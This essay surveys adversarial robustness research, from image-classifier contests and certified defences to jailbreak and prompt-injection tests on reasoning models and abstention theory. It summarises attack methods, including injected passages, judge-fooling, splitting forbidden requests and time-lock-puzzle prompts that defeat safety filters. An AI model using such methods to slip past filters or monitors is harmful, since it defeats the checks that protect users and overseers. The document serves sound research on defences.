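*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made progress less likely. After a decade of work, researchers had not solved the narrow problem of small pixel changes, even though it had a clear goal, a clear limit on the attacker and a simple score. Many of the newer problems have none of these.

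Text attacks are harder to defend against than image attacks because developers cannot easily find the worst one. An image attacker can compute how to adjust each pixel, so a developer can run a strong attack automatically and train against it. Text can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and nobody can write "harmful" as a formula for a program to maximise. Developers therefore train against known attacks and hope that this also protects against unknown ones.

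Defences for language models are harder to evaluate because someone has to decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, and testers usually use another language model as the judge. An attacker can fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that used the same judge to filter its replies would get a perfect score even if it let harmful ones through. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

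Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are plainly harder to attack, and answer that this may be progress in the average case, while the worst case has hardly improved. Others say that preventing a forbidden answer should be easier than classifying images, because the answer is forbidden in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions.

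Part of their case is probably out of date. They wrote that people found better attacks than programs did, but the agent swarm's results suggest that programs have since become much stronger. Their criticism of judges also applies less to agent contests in which ordinary code checks whether the agent took a forbidden action. For scientific work, they recommend well-defined problems that researchers can study rigorously. The bird-or-bicycle contest was an attempt to pose such a problem without a perturbation limit.

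### What a contest adds

Contests bring in independent attackers and can also produce attacks that other people can rerun. Such attacks are valuable because most teams with automated attackers keep their code or models private for fear of misuse. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found only one automated attacker they could reproduce, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios on a recent Gemini model.

Rerunning the same test lets organisers compare models over time. In figures from Schneier on Security, the attack success rate within 15 tries fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5, while the rate for Meta's Muse Spark was 16.5%. But a fixed set of saved attacks eventually becomes a poor test of whether new attacks would work. Attacks saved from the Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, including models that the swarm could still break. Organisers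 should therefore bring in new attackers for each contest and include an old defence every time, so that they can tell whether the defences have improved or the attackers have got worse.

### What should organisers publish?

- *Attempts.* Organisers should give the number of tries by each attacker on each defence, the number of distinct methods, and the share of targets broken after 1, 10, 100 and more tries. Few developers do this for their own models. In a comparison by VentureBeat in 2026, Anthropic gave results for several numbers of tries, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results.
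- *Hours.* Because a count of tries is a poor way to compare people with programs, organisers should also report working time for people and computing time for programs. The attackers who partly broke the honeypots defence published a recording of every keystroke.
- *Skill.* Past results help, but a control is better. Organisers can ask the same attackers to break a defence with a known weakness, without telling them which one it is. If they fail, their failure against the other defences means little.
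- *Access.* Readers need to know whether attackers had the weights, the code, a description of the defence or only its replies. With Llama 3.3 as the protected model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.
- *Near misses.* In the swarm experiment, an agent that used the attacker's chosen tool but got one of three numbers wrong would score 0.82 out of 1, and the researchers would count this as resistance. A defence whose failed attacks mostly score 0.8 is probably close to breaking, while one whose failed attacks all score zero may not be. For an image contest, organisers could publish the pictures that only one judge rejected, along with those that the model labelled correctly but with little confidence.

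## Can better training or more computation remove the mistakes?

A team could win the bird-or-bicycle contest with a model that stays the same throughout, if attackers could find no confident mistake in it. Most work on defences has aimed at something like this. Researchers train models against attacks, prove that certain attacks cannot succeed, combine several views of the same image, or let the model do more computation before it answers.

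### What training and proofs cover

Adversarial training has the best record of these methods, and both leading entries in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up used a version of it. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $p$ for the source of ordinary photographs, $S$ for the set of permitted changes and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training looks for the weights that solve

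$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each photograph $x$, the developers first search for the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most harm. They then adjust the weights to reduce the average loss on the altered photographs, and repeat. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it with a short attack:

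$$\delta_{t}=\operatorname{proj}_S\!\big(\delta_{t-1}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{t-1}),y)\big).$$

Each round moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and "proj" brings the result back within the perturbation limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten rounds, with $\eta$ set to 2 steps and a limit of 8 steps per pixel. They estimated that such training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

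The formula takes a maximum over changes but only an average over photographs. It therefore rewards a low average-case attack error, and a strange bicycle that the source $p$ almost never produces has almost no effect on that average.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in a stated set can alter the model's answer on a given image. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and one label wins with probability at least $q>1/2$. Then no change with an $L_2$ size below

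$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (The model has to estimate $q$ from a sample, so the guarantee itself holds only with high probability.)

With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.25$ and $q=0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a bird-or-bicycle picture, alters each value by less than half an 8-bit step, which is far less than an attacker changes by photographing a different bicycle.

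The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the model calls an odd bicycle a bird on 99% of the noisy copies, the same formula proves that it will call every nearby picture a bird. Goodfellow criticised both methods in 2019 because they leave a fixed model with any ordinary error open to the repeated-mistake attack. He still thought both methods were useful for coping with inputs that differ from the training data, and expected a full solution to need that ability as well.

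For language models, developers cannot write down $S$, the set of permitted changes, because it includes any rewording that leaves the request forbidden. Rando and colleagues point out that some developers disturb the model's internal activity during training as a stand-in for attacks they can't list, but this gives no precise guarantee.

### Slow progress on small changes

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini said that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Benchmark figures do show some progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024, about 3 points above the previous record. Qin's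 team reached 52.8% in 2019, though against different attacks. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 71%, compared with 47% for Qin's team.

The CIFAR-10 model also misclassified 6.3% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker with a copy of it would need to try about 16 of them, on average, to find a mistake.

Protection also weakens when an attack goes beyond those the model was trained on. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked three related models that answer questions about pictures, and counted the rounds needed to force a chosen wrong answer. When the attack could make changes of up to 64 steps, an undefended model lasted 6.2 rounds on average, one trained against changes of up to 2 steps lasted 6.7, and one trained much more heavily against changes of up to 8 steps lasted 25.4. The third model had withstood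 all 100 rounds when changes were limited to 16 steps. A new photograph departs further from the training than these attacks did, since they only made larger changes of a familiar kind.

### Would a bigger model be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what more computation would buy. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted curves of the form

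$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They also let $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated pictures were.

According to the fitted curves, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, even with perfect training pictures. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. That is very roughly a billion times the computation used for the study's best model.

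AutoAttack had fooled the research team's best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test photographs. To find out what was limiting the model, three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal.

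Perturbation limits are usually justified by the assumption that small changes don't change the correct label. That assumption is less reliable for CIFAR-10, because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and attacks on a robust network tend to produce features that people also recognise.

It also makes the 90% ceiling less alarming. If people could correctly label all the images that the model got right, their accuracy over the whole attacked set would be about 90.5%, so much of the predicted shortfall may come from reusing old labels. But the two figures could match partly by luck. The three labellers were colleagues, and they apparently mislabelled more than a tenth of the same photographs even before the attack. Human judges in a contest would throw out most of the invalid images, but removing them all raises the model's accuracy only to 79.5%, and it still gets 1,902 valid images wrong.

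A more recent study examined which images a network accepts, whether or not they resemble photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such images, they measured in how many directions the collection varied:

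$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d=k$. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values. For an undefended network $d$ was about 3,060, while for real photographs of a single class it was about 10.

If a network's "cat" region spreads through nearly the whole space of images, every picture of a dog lies close to it, which would explain why small changes fool the network so easily. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values of $d$. This correlation doesn't prove the explanation, since whatever makes a network robust might also shrink the region. Even the most robust networks still confidently accepted a far wider range of images than people would. Most of these images look like noise, so the bird-or-bicycle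 judges would have rejected them. The study did not count mistakes on clear pictures.

### Many views of one image

In 2024 it briefly seemed that a defence might not need adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) described a classifier inspired by the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees the same object at different levels of detail. The classifier receives four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with random noise, a small shift and slight changes in contrast and colour.

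The second part of the method relies on the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer read a dog as a car, earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog. So the developers trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined their answers with a rule that they called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, and finally takes a middling value for each class instead of the average. Here is an invented example with three layers, one of them badly fooled:

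| | Dog, raw score | Car, raw score | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 7.7 | | |
| Middle value | | | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car" because one layer is extremely confident, but the median is still "dog". To change the median, an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

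Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They reported 78% and 51% with some adversarial training added. Those scores would have beaten the best existing models by 5 and 9 points.

A few months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) checked whether AutoAttack had been strong enough in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have a nearby version that the model would misclassify, then ran the original attack on the retrained model. The attack should have succeeded every time, but succeeded only 60% of the time. The random changes to the image and the CrossMax rule were hiding the gradient, as in many earlier defences.

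They therefore built their attack images on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and tried them on the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture. Accuracy fell at every stage:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard attack, 500 rounds | 54.0% | 34.6% |
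| Built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

They had to train these models themselves from the published code. The larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims were not public, so nobody outside the team could attack them, but both claims relied on the same AutoAttack test that had failed on the smaller models.

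The first version of this evaluation was also wrong, because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. The 2017 contest had a similar safeguard, since its organisers' software enforced the limit on every image.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also been reassured by how attacks on their model looked. An attack that aimed for "cat" produced visible cat-like features, as attacks on robust models often do. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks can produce such features even when a model has very little robustness. TRADESv2's developers had taken the same sign as evidence that their own model was robust during the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, and that evidence now looks weaker.

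### Letting the model reason for longer

The bird-or-bicycle rules allowed a defence plenty of time for extra computation on each picture. At OpenAI, Zaremba and colleagues tested a similar idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, early *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers varied how much reasoning the models did and how much effort the attacker made, without training the models against any of the attacks.

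In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker wrote. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model had up to 25 tries to find an attack that worked, and learned from its failures. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests in which a web page told the model to output the word "COMPROMISED".

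Longer reasoning did not help when the attacker wanted harmful information and could freely reword the request. The attacking model usually succeeded within a few tries, often by removing any sign of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted answers as successful attacks even when OpenAI's policies may have allowed them. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that extra reasoning helps most where the rule is already clear. Attackers who could insert numerical vectors of any size directly into the model's input soon succeeded nearly every time.

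Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

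Finding an attack took roughly twice as much work when the model used the most reasoning. That is useful to an operator, but a contest entry that has to survive for 90 days needs much stronger protection.

The gain was even smaller on images. McDonald and colleagues note that pictures designed to fool another company's model fooled OpenAI's 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. They suggest that extra computation helps mainly when a model can already make sense of attacked inputs. To test this, they told the models to trust the text over the picture, repeating the instruction up to five times. At a limit of 64 steps, the repetition raised the number of rounds needed to break the heavily trained model from 25.4 to 63.2, but the undefended model's number rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. To make the heavily trained model call a football a cube, the attack had to reshape the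 ball into something like a cube, and contest judges might well have rejected the result.

Their evidence about reasoning itself is less clear. On 200 attacked pictures, step-by-step reasoning raised the robust model's accuracy from 62% to 73% and the undefended model's from 38% to 44.5%. They count the second gain as no benefit because it missed a strict threshold for statistical significance, but the two gains, 11 and 6.5 points, are not very far apart. Two much larger undefended models gained 0.5 and 5 points.

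Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. But if attackers can access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows, on tasks built for the purpose, that longer reasoning can also lower accuracy with no attacker present. Standard arithmetic tests did not reveal the problem, but an attacker who can choose any input can choose tasks like the purpose-built ones.

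### Is a lower error rate good enough?

Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers work on reducing both errors on ordinary inputs and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. Goodfellow replied that this gives no protection against someone who can search for a mistake and reuse it.

A lower error rate does help where failed tries are costly, as they are for the man in patterned glasses at the face-recognition gate. In a contest like bird-or-bicycle they cost almost nothing, because attackers can search their own copy of the model. Suppose that between them they try $M$ random photographs, and that the model makes a confident mistake on a share $r$ of such photographs. The defence survives with probability $(1-r)^M$, so an even chance of survival requires

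$$r\approx\frac{0.69}{M}.$$

If $M$ is ten million, the model can make at most one mistake in about 14 million photographs. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate $r$ is that low, the defender would have to test it on about $3/r$, or 43 million, labelled photographs without finding a mistake. That is more than four times as many as the attackers have to check.

Attackers would also choose their images deliberately. Goodfellow notes that they could start with images built to fool other models, which would raise the error rate well above that on ordinary pictures.

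## Can a model win by declining to answer?

A defence can win without classifying every picture correctly if it abstains whenever it would be wrong. The bird-or-bicycle rules let a model abstain on any attack picture, by any method, as long as it met the 80% rule on ordinary pictures. The model still has to detect which of its answers would be wrong, though this seems easier than getting every picture right.

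### Trading coverage for accuracy

Researchers call a model that may abstain a *selective classifier*. It consists of an ordinary classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it answers. Its performance on ordinary inputs comes down to two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=\Pr_{x\sim p}[x\in S],\qquad \text{selective error}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}[h(x)\neq y\mid x\in S].$$

The simplest way to choose $S$ is to abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is below a cut-off. Here is an invented example with 1,000 ordinary photographs:

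| Confidence cut-off | Answered | Mistakes | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 5 | 90% | 0.56% |
| 0.99 | 850 | 1 | 85% | 0.12% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.99, the model makes one mistake instead of 20, which is worthwhile if a person can handle the 150 photographs it declines. The cut-off helps much less against a repeated-mistake attack. Confident mistakes fall from 2% of all inputs to 0.1%, but an attacker with 10,000 tries still causes an error about 90% of the time, compared with 99.5% without the cut-off. As Goodfellow pointed out, abstention changes little unless it brings the rate of confident mistakes to exactly zero. The last row doesn't establish a rate of zero, since a model with no mistakes in 500 answers could still have an error rate of 0.6%.

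Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, saw the same thing in a test of SelectiveNet, then a leading selective classifier. They trained it on eight lower-case handwritten letters. On new letters of the same kind it abstained 21% of the time and got only 0.02% of its answers wrong. When they replaced half the test letters with capitals, which it had never seen, it abstained almost only on those, and its error stayed below 1%. They then took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet abstained on 24% and got 77% wrong. (These figures apparently cover only the attacker's copies, because the other half of that test set was ordinary letters.)

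Goldwasser and colleagues recount that Rivest and Sloan proposed the contest's goal of no confident mistakes in 1988, along with the goal of rarely abstaining. According to the same paper, Kivinen showed two years later that meeting both goals takes an exponential number of examples, even when learning simple rectangles.

### Refusing everything except the entry test

An obvious way to cheat would be to recognise the pictures in the entry test and abstain on everything else, which is why Brown and colleagues kept those pictures private and reserved the right to run further tests. Learning the private set by submitting many defences would have been slow. Each submission reveals only whether the defence passed, which is at most one bit of information. Suppose the private set has 1,000 pictures from a known pool of 30,000. Identifying them takes at least

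$$\log_2\binom{30{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 6{,}300$$

submissions. The organisers announced no limit on defences, but they would surely have noticed thousands of nearly identical entries.

A cheat who knows the pool can store all 30,000 pictures with their labels and answer only on exact copies, without finding out which ones are in the private set. The organisers took their public pictures from OpenImages and did not specify where the private ones came from. If the private ones also came from OpenImages, a large enough lookup table could pass the entry test, and attackers could break it only by finding a picture with the wrong label.

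The review board could spot a lookup table in the code and withhold the prize. A neural network that had learned to answer only on pictures framed and compressed like those in OpenImages would be harder to reject, because the rules allowed a model to abstain on anything suspicious. Newly taken photographs would expose both tricks, but the organisers never set a minimum share of images that a model had to answer in their further tests. Without one, they would have had to decide case by case how much abstaining to allow.

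### Attackers who target the detector as well

Instead of relying on the classifier's confidence, a defender can add a detector that looks for signs of an attack. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's suspicion score and $t$ the level at which the model abstains. The attacker then needs an input with

$$h(x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad g(x)<t.$$

If the detector is also a neural network, an attacker can compute how each pixel affects both the classifier and the detector, and change the picture to fool both at once. Athalye and Carlini attacked the 2017 denoiser and its classifier as one system in much the same way. A confidence cut-off is no harder to beat, because the attacker can keep changing the picture after the label flips until the model is confident enough in the wrong answer.

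Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many failed even against attackers who did not know which defence was in place. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples do not intrinsically differ from natural images in the ways the detectors' designers had assumed.

Later designers tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, but a weak adaptive attack can also give misleading results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) discusses a detector published that year by Raghuram and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4 in $L_2$ size, it missed at most 19% of their adaptive attacks and raised false alarms on at most 20% of ordinary pictures. The classifier itself was wrong on 5%. Even in the worst case, where these failures never overlap, the system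 is right or safely abstains on at least 56% of pictures. Tramèr did not break this detector, but he thought a stronger attack probably would, because the claim implied a much stronger result than its designers had noticed.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Call a detector robust on a photograph $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, on every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without abstaining. Given an attacked image $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

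1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one on which it does give a label, and return that label. If there is none, guess.

The search always finds something, because the original photograph $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector answers on it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds also lies close enough to the original:

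$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

The detector is never wrong within that distance, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The construction is far too slow to use in practice, because step 2 searches an enormous number of images, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. If Raghuram's detector really achieves 56% at a distance of 4, there must be a slow classifier that achieves 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10% at that distance. An earlier detector was claimed to achieve 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier that achieves 75% at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied a breakthrough of this kind, which none of their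 designers had claimed. Most of those designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

Perhaps a very slow classifier can be that much better than a fast one. Tramèr could not rule this out, but he thought a shortage of data limited progress more than a shortage of computation. His comparison figures are from 2021, and classifiers have improved since. The factor of two does fit well for defences that come with proofs. The best certified classifier he cites guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps, and a certified detector guaranteed 37% at up to 8 steps.

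The theorem doesn't directly cover unrestricted adversarial examples. It requires a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above, and a new photograph of a strange bicycle has no original to measure the distance from. The theorem doesn't directly cover a sticker placed over part of a picture either, because the usual measure of a sticker's size is not a distance that obeys the inequality.

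But a winning bird-or-bicycle defence would also have to withstand small changes, and the theorem applies to those. Suppose the defence labels 80% of ordinary pictures correctly and never makes a confident mistake. On those pictures, it is then a robust detector against any change too small to make the bird or bicycle unclear. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that gets at least 80% of ordinary pictures right under any change up to half as large. So a team that relies on abstention still has to solve much of the original problem, though this is less difficult with two easy classes than with the ten in CIFAR-10.

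### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that abstention can protect a model even when attackers can send any input. They assume that the training examples are i.i.d. and correctly labelled, and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules and stays the same during the attack. The class must have a finite *VC dimension* $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules that split a line at a cut-off, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, $d=1$. Such rules can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

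The attacker may know the training data, the trained model and the algorithm. He sends $n$ inputs, as many as there were training examples, and the defender sees all of them, without labels, before deciding which to answer. The algorithm, Rejectron, then does the following:

1. Train a rule $h$ that fits all the training examples.
2. Search the class for another rule $c$ that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
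3. If there is one, abstain wherever $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule also fits the training examples. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, the search in step 2 could pick the true rule as $c$, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, which means there can be at most $1/\tau$ rounds. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of ordinary inputs it rejects is at most

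$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\tau}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

Suppose $d=10$ and there are a million training examples and a million test inputs. If the defender may abstain on 20% of ordinary inputs, as in the contest, the formula limits errors to about 0.2% of test inputs, or some 2,100 mistakes. Guaranteeing no mistakes requires $\tau$ below $1/n$. The bound on abstentions then exceeds $2d\log_2(2n)$, which is greater than 1 for every $n$, so it guarantees nothing. A cleverer proof could not help much in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues also found classes for which errors and abstentions together must be at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

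Like the contest, the theorem limits abstentions only on ordinary inputs. No useful limit is possible for the attacker's inputs, because the attacker may send only inputs that the training examples give no information about. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives a natural compromise, in which the abstention rate on test inputs is at most the rate on ordinary ones plus the statistical distance between the two sources. That distance is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

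Examining the whole batch defeats the repeated-mistake attack. A single misread letter looks unremarkable, but 3,000 near-copies of it form a dense cluster on which another plausible rule disagrees with $h$. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a very simple version of this approach on the letters that had fooled SelectiveNet. They trained a second model to tell training letters from test letters, and abstained on letters that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable cut-off, both errors and abstentions were low.

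For large neural networks, $d$ is so big that the bound is useless at realistic values of $n$. Step 2 can also be very hard to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that stay efficient as inputs get more complex, for simple classes such as rules with one flat boundary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to systems that learn by imitation, and says that efficient algorithms of this kind rely on assumptions about the training inputs.

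### Deciding on each input as it arrives

Few operators can wait for a whole batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a model that receives $T$ inputs one at a time. The attacker may replace any ordinary input with one of his choice before the model sees it. The model answers or abstains, then learns the true label. Mistakes count against it, as do abstentions on ordinary inputs, but abstentions on the attacker's inputs do not.

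Suppose the model has to learn a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1. It stores the highest number labelled "below" and the lowest labelled "above", abstains on inputs between them, and answers on all others, so it never makes a mistake. The attacker's inputs can only narrow the gap, and ordinary inputs fall into it less and less often. Over $T$ inputs, the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most about $2\ln T$, or 18 for 10,000 inputs.

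Answering only when certain doesn't work for richer classes. If the true rule might include a second, tiny interval anywhere on the line, the model can never be certain about a new point between two known negatives, so it would abstain almost everywhere. Goel and colleagues therefore let the model risk a mistake when being wrong would rule out many of the remaining rules. The model keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and measures their variety by the chance that $k$ random ordinary inputs could still receive every combination of labels. If at least 60% of that variety would remain whichever answer is correct, the model abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more variety, so a mistake reduces the variety to 60% or less of its previous value. Whenever the variety becomes negligible, the model lowers $k$ by one. On average, it makes at most $d^2\ln T$ mistakes and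 $6d$ abstentions on ordinary inputs. For $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$ inputs, the limits are about 920 mistakes and 60 abstentions, however many inputs the attacker replaces.

Calculating those chances requires the distribution of ordinary inputs, which nobody knows for photographs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that without it, an attacker can force the total of mistakes and needless abstentions over $T$ inputs up to order $\sqrt T$, even when $d=1$. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, found that reducing one kind of error increases the other. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either $T^{\alpha}/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ needless abstentions on average. With a million inputs and $\alpha=1/2$, that means an average of at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.

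Yu and Blanchard's algorithm keeps both mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs below order $T$ against attackers who choose their inputs in advance. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) closes the remaining gap for such attackers and improves the result for a known distribution to order $d\log T$ mistakes, with at most two expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. When the distribution is unknown and the attacker adapts, guarantees exist for some classes, such as linear classifiers, but the general question appears to be open.

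### Can a filter refuse on a language model's behalf?

Language models often abstain with the help of a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts or replies. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model.

Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that takes little computation to lock but a fixed, much larger amount to open. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle, then writes a prompt with a language model, using the puzzle's bits to make the model's random choices between possible next words. The prompt therefore reads like an ordinary one. The target model recovers the bits, opens the puzzle and obeys the request. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter without enough time to open the puzzle cannot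 tell the prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check replies, and it holds even when the filter is slower than the model. The result concerns cases in which harm is hard to recognise, so it doesn't apply to a filter that only has to find a known password.

They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. This goes further than the theorems, which show only that some models defeat every such filter. They admit that the models they construct are contrived, since each must look for hidden puzzles and follow them, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. A developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but a capable model may well decode disguised requests that a small filter that uses little compute misses. The bird-or-bicycle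 rules avoided this imbalance by allowing the part that decided when to abstain to be as large as the classifier, within the limit of a minute per picture.

### What could enter a one-image-at-a-time contest?

Defences that use confidence cut-offs or detectors could enter a contest that allows abstention. They could even have entered the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which banned memory and batches, if its organisers had allowed abstention. A certified classifier that abstains whenever it can't prove its answer stable could enter too. Tramèr notes that this is a practical, approximate way to turn a robust classifier into a detector. But each of these defences is a fixed selective classifier, and a single confident mistake on a new photograph would eliminate it.

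Rejectron could not enter as designed, because it needs more than one picture at a time to make its comparison. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a team could have run it on the attack pictures published each Friday and submitted the result as a new defence. The guarantee would cover only those pictures, not the ones attackers chose afterwards.

The sequential methods need a memory and the true label after each answer. A contest could provide both, since human judges already label the attack pictures. Its rules would also have to allow some mistakes, because for all but the simplest classes these methods learn partly by making them.

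## Can a model that changes while in use win?

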